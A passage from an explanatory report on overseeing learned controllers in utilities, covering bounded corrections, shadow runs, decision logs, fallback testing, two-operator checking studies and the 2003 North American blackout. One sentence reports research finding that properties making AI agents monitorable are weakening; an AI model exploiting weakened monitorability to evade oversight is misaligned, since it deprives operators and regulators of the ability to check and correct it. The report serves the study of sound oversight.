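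A separate device can clip any dose outside a fixed range. A tighter arrangement keeps the formula in charge and lets the learned controller only correct it:

dose = formula's dose + learned correction (never more than 0.2 up or down)

On the worst days on record, the formula alone has kept the outlet level between 0.7 and 1.5. If a correction shifts the level by no more than its own size, the level will stay between 0.5 and 1.7, whatever the network has learned. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control* applies the same reasoning to pumped storage. If the base controller alone can meet the plant's firm obligations and can always absorb the correction, engineers can certify the worst case without understanding the learned part.

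With this limit, Thursday's wrong dose would have been 1.4 instead of 1.1 and the outlet level 0.8 instead of 0.5. Tuesday's correct dose would also have been 1.4, and the outlet level would have risen to 1.3 for a while, wasting some chlorine. The limit restricts good and mistaken doses alike, which the operator couldn't tell apart at 03:00 either, so whoever sets its width must choose how much benefit to give up. The guarantee also depends on the formula's past record, so it may not hold in a storm worse than any so far.

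The plant also needs a rule for what happens when a check rejects an action. *BALLAST*, which protects a control network by repeatedly changing its configuration, keeps the current configuration for one more interval. That is harmless in a network, but it can be harmful to keep yesterday's dose while the river changes, so a dosing system should fall back on the formula instead. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes earlier work on such a design, in which a supervisory layer accepts a learned action only if it meets set conditions for stability and safety, and otherwise switches to a fallback controller.

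When a controller keeps learning in service and a check replaces one of its risky actions with a safe one, the log has to attribute the bad result to the risky action. *BALLAST* warns that if the log records the safe action instead, the controller learns that the safe default is bad.

The next step is to test the controller in simulation, where it can face a hundred severe storms, a stuck sensor or a failed pump without affecting anyone's drinking water. The results depend on the simulator, and many modern simulators are themselves trained on plant records. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) acknowledges that its simulator learned from a single treatment plant, where nobody had varied the settings as an experiment, so its predictions about different settings reflect associations and not necessarily causes. At the chlorine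 plant, for example, operators have always raised the dose when a storm arrived, and the chlorine level has often dipped anyway, so the records show high doses together with low readings. A simulator trained on them could predict that more chlorine lowers the level, and a controller tested on it would score well for cutting the dose in a storm.

The wastewater simulator does not explicitly model gradual changes such as the growth of biofilm (layers of microbes on surfaces), so it would need periodic retraining. Its makers propose using it to screen ideas that an operator then reviews, not to design a controller.

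After simulation, the plant runs the new controller in shadow mode. The controller receives live readings and calculates a dose every ten minutes, but the dose goes only to a log while the old formula continues to run the pump. Over 90 days this gives about 13,000 pairs of doses. If 1 percent of the pairs differ by more than 0.3, engineers have 130 cases to examine. One would be Tuesday, when the formula kept the dose at 1.6 and the outlet level rose to 1.5, so the lower dose would have been better. On Thursday the level stayed at 1.0 with the formula's 1.6, so 1.1 would have been too little. Operators who follow these comparisons also learn how the new controller behaves before they have to supervise it.

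In shadow mode, however, the controller's doses are never applied, so their effects can't be observed. A controller that overcorrects because of the 30-minute delay would make the level swing if it ran the pump. In the shadow log, its corrections would look only slightly too large, because the formula brings the level back each time. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests at real plants only in shadow mode, and concludes that they support using the system to screen options and advise operators, but don't show a benefit from letting it run a plant. It also warns against relying on averages, because a 43.6 percent reduction in one measure of poor decisions came mainly from one of the plants. The chlorine plant should therefore follow the shadow run with a period of limited live control, perhaps allowing corrections of up to 0.05 in calm weather with an engineer present.

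### Records that allow reconstruction

Once the controller is running the pump, somebody will eventually ask why it did what it did on a particular night. For Thursday at 03:00, with the 0.2 limit in place, a sufficient record might look like this:

| What the plant stores | Entry |
|---|---|
| Readings exactly as the controller received them | Cloudiness 1, outlet chlorine 1.0, flow 400 cubic metres an hour |
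| Version of the controller | 4.2, in service since 3 March |
| Dose the controller requested | 1.1 |
| Dose after the limits | 1.4 |
| Independent evidence | Hand-held meter at 03:38: cloudiness 6 |
| What the operator did | Switched to the formula at 03:40 |

The first two lines are the easiest to lose. Many data systems correct a bad reading afterwards, which hides the value the controller received. A vendor may also overwrite version 4.2 with 4.3 overnight. If the plant keeps the original readings and the old version, engineers can feed Thursday's readings into that version and should get 1.1 again. They can then change one reading at a time. When they change the cloudiness from 1 to 6, the dose returns to 1.6, so they have found the cause without interpreting the controller's weights. This test explains one decision, but it doesn't show how the controller will behave in a storm, and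 it can miss cases in which two readings matter only in combination.

An AI agent built on a language model is harder to replay because the same input can produce different answers. The plant therefore has to store each answer, along with every document and message the agent read and every command it sent. Overseeing such agents may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

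### A fallback that still works

The operator's last move on Thursday was to switch to the formula, and the plant's arrangement depends on the formula still working. Google's cooling controller also had conventional rules to fall back on. But rules go out of date when nobody uses them. Suppose the plant's supplier starts to deliver chlorine solution at 15 percent strength instead of 10. The learned controller measures the rise in chlorine at the outlet and slows the pump within the hour. Nobody updates the formula's "normal rate", because the formula isn't running. When an operator switches to it in an emergency a year later, it starts by adding 50 percent more chlorine than the water needs.

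To prevent this, the plant can run on the fallback for a few hours every month and after every change to equipment or chemicals. Engineers check that the level stays within limits, that the switch disconnects the learned controller, and that the alarms still sound. Like manual practice, these tests will mostly happen on quiet days, so engineers should also run data from a past storm through the formula.

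If the plant still runs on the formula and uses the AI only for corrections, much of this exercise happens during normal operation because the fallback is always running. Switching off the AI just sets the correction to zero.

### How dependent are utilities already?

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order opens an inquiry, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, and it contains no findings about how well staff understand their systems. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. Afreen (2026), in *New York now requires utilities to report their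 AI use*, adds that reports will be due twice a year and must state whether a system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes demand forecasts as well as controllers. Utility Dive mostly mentions uses other than control, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment, analysing drone images of trees near power lines and serving customers. The regulators' worries include hallucinations, lack of transparency and "functional brittleness". This is good evidence that AI has spread through New York's utilities and that the commission is concerned, but weak evidence that operators there depend on controllers they can't explain.

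An inventory is still a sensible start, particularly when staff have forgotten how a system works or only the vendor knows, because a utility can't ask a vendor about a feature it doesn't know it bought. An inventory helps less with a learned controller that nobody can explain. The label "classical machine learning" would cover both a harmless forecast and a network that sets chlorine doses.

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Utility Dive, October 2026), Wilden quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". This is one person's judgement, so it isn't evidence of what share of utilities have this problem. Wilden also reports that AI output nobody can audit is holding back wider use, which suggests that some utilities have noticed the problem and are limiting their use of AI because of it.

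CIGRE, an international association of power grid specialists, had warned earlier in its *Proposal for the Creation of a New Working Group* (2021), which stated as a fact that the loss of the human in the loop "is reducing operational understanding" of what AI decisions may lead to. CIGRE's wording was more careful by the time the group had finished its work in 2024. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* says that less human oversight "can lead to a diminished understanding" of the effects. Both passages introduce the subject by explaining why it needs study, and both start from concerns about financial markets rather than from observations in a control room.

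In late 2022 and early 2023, the group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them from grid operators. It asked them where they used or considered AI, what stood in the way and what would help. CIGRE's warning is plausible, since it follows from the same reasoning as Bainbridge's, but the survey neither confirms nor refutes it because it did not test whether anyone understood the systems less than before. The group's leader, Marot (2024), and several colleagues also used a survey of 110 experts to argue that grid companies should change their research practices to develop AI tools faster while keeping the quality of testing high. A company in a hurry will find it harder to maintain that quality, because shadow runs take months and severe storms cannot be scheduled.

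A regulator could measure how much operators depend on AI more directly than these sources do. It could pick one AI-influenced decision from the previous month at each utility and give the staff a day to reconstruct it from their records. It could also ask them to work a shift with the AI switched off, first in a simulator, and record which tasks they could no longer finish on time. New York's twice-yearly reports would be a convenient place to publish the results.

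## Whether a second operator catches more errors

Plant managers who doubt that one operator would notice a controller's mistake can put two on every shift. Two-person checks are common in dangerous industries, although Watson and Sides say in *Check Mate* that people trust them despite a lack of evidence. The airline pilots' union ALPA argues in *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* that two sets of eyes and hands help to find and correct errors quickly. The union has an interest in that conclusion, and it concedes that nobody keeps statistics on the accidents that pilots avert.

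The theoretical case is simple arithmetic. If each operator notices a fault with probability p, each misses it with probability 1 − p, and both miss it with probability (1 − p)². Therefore:

chance that at least one of them notices = 1 − (1 − p)²

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one operator notices 70 percent of faults, two should notice 91 percent and three 97 percent. The formula is based on the assumptions that people watch as carefully together as they would alone, and that they miss faults independently, so a fault one operator misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second.

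Both premises can fail at the chlorine plant. Each operator may skip the hand sample, thinking the other has probably taken it. Or the outlet sensor may be stuck at 1.0, so two careful operators looking at the same screen both see nothing wrong.

### Skitka's crews

Skitka tested pairs on the same simulated flight task as in the experiment on automation bias. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

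Skitka varied the training too. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors (following wrong instructions), to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after simply being told to check the aid. A warning may help people question an instruction they are given, but they still won't know when to look for an unannounced event.

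The experiment was large enough to rule out the full benefit that the formula predicts. If a student working alone missed 1.85 of the six events, or 31 percent, a pair should have missed only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected a difference that large, but it could not reliably have detected a smaller one. For example, if each partner noticed a quarter fewer events than a student working alone, the pair would have missed about 1.4 events instead of 1.85.

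The co-pilot's role also made it hard for them to help. The formula counts an event as caught when either person notices it, but Skitka's co-pilots had to notice it, tell the pilot and get the pilot to press a button. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, and the pilot could follow a wrong instruction before the co-pilot had time to object. Control room operators often have more time, but they may also have to persuade a colleague who has already decided.

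Skitka's collaborators at NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. According to Skitka, however, that study had no pilots working alone for comparison. It therefore can't show whether the second pilot prevented some errors.

### Sharing a task and doing less of it

Social loafing, the drop in individual effort when several people share responsibility for a task, could explain why Skitka's pairs did no better. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people working in groups of three also made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

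Working with others can also make people try harder. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, and some work harder to compensate for a weak partner. According to Cymek, loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do exactly the same thing. Two operators watching one reliable controller on identical screens fit this description fairly well.

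*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how often each person checked the automation, which Skitka had not done. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant, where they calculated orders for chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised an automated process. To check one of the automation's decisions fully, they had to click on two readings and compare them with what the automation reported.

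Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next desk was checking the same process and that only the team's result would count. Partitions separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk.

| Who checked | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 | 59% |
| At least one partner in a pair | 125 | 87% |
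| Formula's prediction for two people who each check as much as one working alone | 137 | 95% |

Each partner made about 25 percent fewer checks than a person working alone. Together, the partners covered an average of 125 decisions, compared with 112 for a person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not make the system more reliable, but the experiment had too few pairs to support that conclusion. If the averages are accurate, the pairs achieved about half the gain the formula predicts.

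The missing half seems to come entirely from reduced effort. Two people who each independently check 59 percent of decisions should cover 83 percent between them, and the pairs covered slightly more than that. But even in a session much shorter than a control room shift, the pairs' advantage over people working alone didn't last. It was clearest in the first eight minutes and had almost disappeared in most of the remaining 40, as people working alone checked more and partners checked less.

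The automation in this experiment never failed, so the results cover checking but not fault detection. Cymek measured both in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair as a whole did no better than one person.

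Another group also worked in pairs, but expected to learn afterwards how each of them had performed. Individually, these participants checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and together each pair found more. The feedback came too late to teach them anything during the task, so expecting it must have improved their performance.

### How much loafing cancels the gain?

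A loss of 25 percent doesn't automatically make a second person useless. If each partner notices faults with probability 0.75p and their misses are independent, the pair only equals one person when:

1 − (1 − 0.75p)² = p, so when p = 8/9, or about 89 percent

| One person alone | Each partner after a 25% loss | Pair after the loss | Pair without any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 61% | 75% |
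| 70% | 52.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% | More than 99% |

If an operator working alone finds more than 89 percent of failures, a pair does worse, because relaxing makes that operator miss more additional failures than a relaxed colleague catches. Below 89 percent, the pair should still do better than one operator. If people find 70 percent of failures alone and also 70 percent in pairs, instead of the expected 77, reduced effort can't be the whole explanation.

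The partners may have tended to miss the same failures. A modest overlap would be enough, with both partners missing 30 percent of failures rather than the 23 percent expected if their misses were independent. Failures that are hard for anyone to see would cause this overlap, as would busy moments that distract both people.

The experiment may also have been too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 77 percent, researchers would need about 550 failures in each arrangement, even if each failure counted as a separate trial. About 50 would be enough to detect a rise from 70 to 91 percent. A small experiment that finds two operators no better than one could therefore easily have missed a modest gain, though it is good evidence against the full rise to 91 percent.

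Adding more operators doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Cymek and colleagues report that in 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated what happens if each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Suppose one operator working alone notices 90 percent of faults, and each additional operator lowers everyone's individual rate by 13.5 percentage points (15 percent of 90). Two operators then notice 94.5 percent of faults between them, three notice 94.9 percent, and four notice 93.5 percent. Five notice 89.3 percent, which is fewer than one operator alone.

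### Checks done one after another

Two operators can check the same controller at different times. One might check its doses at midnight and the other at 2 a.m., much as two radiologists read the same mammogram. Anyone designing a shift log has to decide whether the second operator should see what the first one found.

Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022 in another simulated chemical plant, where people checked the quality of products while doing two other tasks. In one of the two versions Cymek describes, the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, and neither reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers received the ratings of a highly reliable partner and checked much less, but they did not use the time they saved to do more of their other work. In both versions, the pair still found more defects than one person.

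How well a second person checks can depend on how reliable the first was. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people who checked for errors after someone else. According to Cymek's summary, these second checkers spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been very reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable. People may be influenced more by what they see of a colleague's work than by the colleague's reputation. In another experiment Cymek describes, inspectors heard that their partner was highly experienced, then saw that the partner had found only 66 percent of the flaws. They performed no worse than inspectors who had heard nothing about their partner.

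Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in one image out of ten. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, partners could not see each other's marks and searched for as long as people working alone. Single inspectors found 39.8 percent of the targets and pairs found 70.9 percent. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for single inspectors.

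This result is close to what the formula predicts. The first and second inspectors found about 50 and 46 percent of the errors on their own, and if their misses had been independent, each pair would have found 72.6 percent. But the misses were almost certain to be independent, because the computers were not really connected. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had only believed they were working together.

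In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. A script actually placed the marks, all of them correctly, and stopped marking in the last quarter of the session. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, so there was no clear sign of loafing. When second inspectors' results were combined with the real results of first inspectors, the pairs found 67 percent of the targets.

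The contrast with the 2022 result may come from workload, since a person with only one task has less reason to save effort, though Cymek notes that the experiments also differ in other ways. Control room operators usually have several things to do at once, so the chemical plant experiment is the closer comparison. An operator who takes over at two and reads "doses checked, all normal" in the log is in the same position as the second checkers who cut back on checking.

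### A machine as the first checker

An operator who reviews a learned controller's decisions is already a second checker, even when working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment by Cymek and two colleagues, tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a machine. In it, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. In half of the conditions, a robot arm supposedly inspected each board first and marked the defects it found. It marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter.

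Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for students who worked alone. Yet they searched as much of each board, spent as long searching and rated their effort as highly as the students who worked alone. The researchers suspect that they looked without taking in what they saw, as some people do when a reading contradicts an automated aid. The finding is tentative because it is based on only five defects per person and would narrowly miss statistical significance in a two-sided test.

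The robot still helped. Students working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects. With the robot, fewer than two would be missed on average, provided that nobody removed a correct mark. If people had searched as well after the robot as they did alone, fewer than one would have been missed, so the loss of attention doubled the number of defects that neither caught. Plant managers who look only at overall accuracy would not notice this loss, because the combined result was still far better than a person's alone.

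A second human operator would then be a third checker, with two partners to rely on. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, which a plant with a learned controller and a two-person shift would have.

### Laboratory partners and real colleagues

Most of the partners in these experiments were strangers who worked together, or thought they did, for 45 to 90 minutes, and many could not speak to each other. Researchers need such restrictions to measure individual effort, but they rule out much of the help a colleague can give. A real second operator can ask "did you see that?", take over during a break, or walk to the river with a hand-held meter while the first stays at the desk. The pair formula leaves all of this out, so a second operator may be worth having even if detection hardly improves.

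Other differences suggest that laboratory studies understate loafing. Participants try harder because they know they are being studied. Researchers quoted in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* expect motivation to fall much more during long shifts of routine work with little feedback, and they want tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

The students in each pair also did not differ in rank. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers said that double-checking medicine doses can reduce each person's sense of responsibility, that people skip the check under time pressure, and that they tend to defer to authority. A junior operator checking a shift supervisor's decision may defer in the same way. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying possible weaknesses in a team than for predicting how many faults it will catch.

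### Designing the team

Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, just expecting it restored a pair's advantage over a single operator. Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

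A plant could log which operators open the raw readings before accepting a dose, and review the record with each of them monthly. Such clicks are easy to count, but they are weak evidence that an operator checked the readings carefully. The students in the robot experiment kept searching the boards but noticed less. Scoring each operator separately on faults planted in a simulator would be a better measure.

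**Separate roles** prevent loafing by making one person clearly responsible for each task, but no one else is there to catch what that person misses. Suppose one operator watching all the screens notices 70 percent of faults, and two watching them together notice only 77 percent because each is a quarter less likely to notice a fault when sharing the work. Dividing the screens between them catches more faults only if watching half as many raises each operator's rate above 77 percent.

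A more promising arrangement is for one operator to run the plant while the other checks the controller against independent evidence, with the two swapping roles halfway through the shift. The checker should have few other duties. The co-pilots in Skitka's study had a nominally separate role, but their arithmetic took attention away from monitoring. Telephone calls and permits could distract a real second operator in the same way.

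**Different data sources** deal with misses that more effort can't prevent. Suppose 20 percent of the chlorine plant's faults are sensor faults that the main screen does not reveal, and an operator notices 75 percent of the rest. The results, with full effort and otherwise independent misses, would be:

| Arrangement | Faults noticed |
|---|---|
| One operator with the main screen | 60% |
| Two operators with the same screen | 75% |
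| Any number of operators with the same screen | Never more than 80% |
| One operator who also has a separate sensor and hand samples | 75% |
| Two operators, one of whom has the separate evidence | 90% |

The fourth row assumes that the extra evidence makes sensor faults as easy to notice as other faults. If so, the evidence improves detection as much as a second operator would, and a sensor costs less than an operator's salary. A plant that can afford only one should probably buy the sensor first. A plant that already has two operators gains most by having them work from different displays.

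**Judgement before discussion** means that each operator writes down what is wrong, and what to do about it, before hearing the other's opinion. The reason for this rule is that early choices can influence later ones when people decide one after another, an effect studied at Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research centre. There is little evidence that the rule brings a large benefit. Cymek's pairs found about as many targets whether or not the second inspector saw marks. In a Dutch study of mammograms that Cymek cites, independent readings detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

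Writing first also takes time. On the hot day at the chlorine plant, the best arrangement left a margin of four minutes, and two minutes of silent writing would have used half of it. The rule fits slow decisions better, such as whether a month of unusual doses means the controller has drifted.

Once both operators have written something down, they have to discuss it. Airlines train crews to do this through crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA describe as a response to accidents in which the crew was at fault. The training is partly meant to ensure that pilots draw on their teammates' opinions. It addresses cases where a co-pilot notices something but doesn't say so, which neither a better sensor nor individual scores would correct.

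The plant also needs a rule for disagreements. The pair formula applies only if one person's suspicion is enough for the plant to act. If both operators must agree, two people who each notice 70 percent of faults will act on 49 percent of them, fewer than either would alone. If the plant acts on any suspicion, it will also act on both people's false alarms. At the chlorine plant, either operator could therefore be allowed to divert water to the holding tank, which is easy to reverse. Shutting the main to the town could require both to agree or a hand sample to confirm the fault.

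## How control rooms check one another

Two operators in one room usually share a set of screens, so a program that stalls without warning can mislead both of them. People in another control room, with their own computers, may still notice that something is wrong. Power grids depend heavily on this outside check because when a line fails, its power moves at once onto other lines, including those of neighbouring companies.

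### Who does what in North America

NERC's rules divide the operation of the grid among several roles. Three of them matter most here:

| Role | What its staff see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission operator | Flows, voltages and switch positions on its own lines, and some of its neighbours' | Switch lines, ask power stations to support the voltage, cut off customers |
| Balancing authority | Total production, demand and exchange with neighbours | Raise or lower production, change imports, call on reserves |
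| Reliability coordinator | A whole region and the edges of the adjoining ones | Give orders to the other two, and to power stations and local distribution companies |

One organisation can have more than one role. CAISO, for example, is a balancing authority, a transmission operator and a reliability coordinator. Suppose an area should be importing 2,500 megawatts but is importing 2,700. The balancing authority sees a shortfall of 200 megawatts and can cover it from any power station. The transmission operator knows that one of those stations is connected through a line that is already full. The reliability coordinator may see that a second line would overload if a generator in the next company's area failed.

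For that wider view, coordinators rely on two programs. The first, a state estimator, combines thousands of measurements with a model of the grid to work out the flow on every line. If 400 megawatts enter a substation, two lines carry away 150 each and the town takes 100, the numbers fit. If one meter shows 250, the program can detect an error. But if the model includes a line that is disconnected, no set of flows will fit the measurements, and the program may give no usable answer. The second program, contingency analysis, applies the N-1 test to the estimator's result by simulating the loss of each important component in turn.

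A standard in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* requires a coordinator to deal with threats to its area by acting directly or issuing operating instructions. Recipients must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would break a safety, equipment or legal requirement. When an instruction comes by telephone, the recipient repeats it back and the sender confirms it. Control rooms also exchange readings automatically every few seconds.

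Coordinators also have duties towards each other. NERC's *Changes to Functional Model Version 5 Terminology* (2012) proposed adding reliability "among adjoining" areas to the definition of the role, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a more precise division of duties in *Order No. 817* (2015). NERC enforces its own standards, monitors the grid and trains personnel, but it does not run the grid, as Robb (2026) told Congress on its behalf.

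### A lighter hand in Europe

Europe's national transmission operators, such as TenneT and Swissgrid, generally both run the lines and balance the grid. In the European Union, regional coordination centres such as Coreso in Brussels and TSCNET in Munich sit a level above the operators. The centres merge the operators' grid models into a common one, calculate how much power can cross borders, and look for overloads in the plans for the coming hours and days.

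A centre can issue "coordinated actions" on cross-border capacity and grid security. An operator must carry them out unless they would breach its own security limits, in which case it must report its reasons. On most other matters, the centres only make recommendations. They do not direct the grid in real time, so an operator with a sudden overload must resolve it with the neighbouring operators.

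This leaves less doubt about who is responsible in an emergency, but nobody above the operators has both a live view and the power to give orders. Checks made the day before can also be wrong. *A day-ahead market model for power systems* (2026) reports many near misses, including one in 2019 when an error in forecasting network capacity led to the export of a third of Switzerland's generation to the German market, which overloaded numerous lines.

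### Ohio, 14 August 2003

North America's system of checks had its worst failure on August 14, 2003, when an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The main source is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was MISO, the Midwest's grid organisation, while its neighbour AEP's was PJM.

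| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result because its model includes a disconnected line. An analyst corrects this by 13:07, forgets to switch the automatic runs back on, and goes to lunch. |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls. |
| 14:40 | MISO's staff discover that the estimator is not running. They restart it, but it fails because of another line, out of service since 14:02. |
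| 15:05 | The first of three major lines serving Cleveland touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 15:32 | The second line does the same. |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects for good. |
| 16:04 | MISO's programs are fully back in operation. |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line, Sammis-Star, disconnects and the cascade begins. |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are off. |

FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. Only the alarms had stopped. Nothing was set up to warn operators of that, so they took the silence to mean a normal afternoon. The company's computer engineers received automatic messages when two servers failed, and at 15:08 they restarted one. It appeared to be running properly, but the engineers did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

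AEP telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to say that a line the two companies shared had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no sign of it. At 15:19 AEP called again, with confirmation from its own equipment at the site. Because of the stalled program, FirstEnergy had no alarms, and it replied that it saw no problem. That reply misled AEP, which decided a minute later to treat its own correct reading as a "fluke" while it looked for an explanation.

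More calls followed from 15:35. The Perry nuclear plant reported disturbances three times, and on the third call warned that it was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew had seen a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, and FirstEnergy could see that the line they named was still carrying power. At 15:56 PJM warned that Sammis-Star was overloaded beyond its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, perhaps partly because its records put that limit at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of power flow, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have exceeded the limit used by the other three control rooms but not the one used by FirstEnergy, which ran the line.

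The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed would have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody ordered it. The 1,500 megawatts was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at the time, and customers eventually lost 61,800 megawatts. At 15:35, AEP had asked PJM to cut power trades by 350 megawatts, through a procedure that normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. The line this was meant to protect disconnected six minutes after the request, and investigators found that cutting the trades would have made little difference.

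MISO's power to intervene is harder to judge. The Task Force states that dispatchers at FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority and the duty to cut off customers in such an emergency, but it also concludes that MISO lacked clear responsibility and authority, and a clear view of FirstEnergy's grid. Formal permission may have been of little use to dispatchers who had seldom or never used it and could not see a reason to.

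### Which safeguards failed together

The two main computer failures had separate causes. One program stalled while processing an alarm, and the other had the wrong status for a line and then a switch that somebody forgot. That they overlapped was less of a freak accident than it seems, since MISO regarded its programs as still under development and FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before. Several other safeguards did depend on each other:

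| Safeguard | Why it failed | Linked to the stalled alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's backup server | It took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later | Yes |
| Telephone warnings | FirstEnergy's operators compared them with screens that showed no alarms | Yes |
| MISO's monitor of key lines | Its model still included the first lost line | Partly, because FirstEnergy could not report a loss it did not know about |
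| MISO's state estimator | Wrong line data, then automatic runs left off | No |
| FirstEnergy's contingency analysis | Nobody consulted it, even after the generator shut down at 13:31 | Not at first, since the alarms were still working |

The three lines to Cleveland also failed from a common cause, trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit when it failed. The N-1 test works best when a second loss is unlikely before operators can respond to the first.

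Control rooms still lose their software fairly often. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 231 reported outages of such systems lasting more than half an hour between 2020 and 2024, nearly one a week across the North American grid. Software was the leading cause. A neighbouring control room therefore has to be a working backup on ordinary days as well as in a crisis.

### Do more layers make a grid safer?

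The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact unexpectedly with the rest.

During the 2003 cascade, for example, relays disconnected high-voltage lines that had no short circuit. Many such lines have relays whose slowest setting backs up equipment further away by responding to the low voltage and high current of a distant short circuit. Heavy overloads that afternoon produced the same pattern. The Task Force names these disconnections as one of three main reasons the blackout spread so far. Coordination between control rooms can also have side effects. Before the Iberian blackout of 2025, measures that Spanish and French operators took to calm oscillations raised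 the voltage.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations started from the observation that some organisations do very dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, their project began with a workshop on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. They concluded that neither redundancy nor technology alone explained the record, and that staff also had a habit of asking what they might be missing. This explanation is plausible, but the project chose organisations that had avoided disaster and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether their safety came from good habits or luck.

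Grids posed a further problem for this research because no single organisation controls all the parts. *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (Schulman, Roe and colleagues, 2004) examined that problem, and Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* drew on a long study of the Californian grid to examine it in the control room. Nuclear plants try to keep both their inputs and their procedures steady, but demand, weather and power trades kept changing on the Californian grid, so its operators kept the supply steady by changing how they worked.

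Schulman and Roe sort this work by how unsettled the grid is and how many options the operators have. When the grid is calm and reserves are plentiful, operators can prepare for trouble in advance. When the grid is unsettled but they still have options, they can act at the last moment. The risky combination is an unsettled grid and few options, because each fix may then cause the next problem. To calm the grid in that situation, operators can order drastic steps such as cutting off customers.

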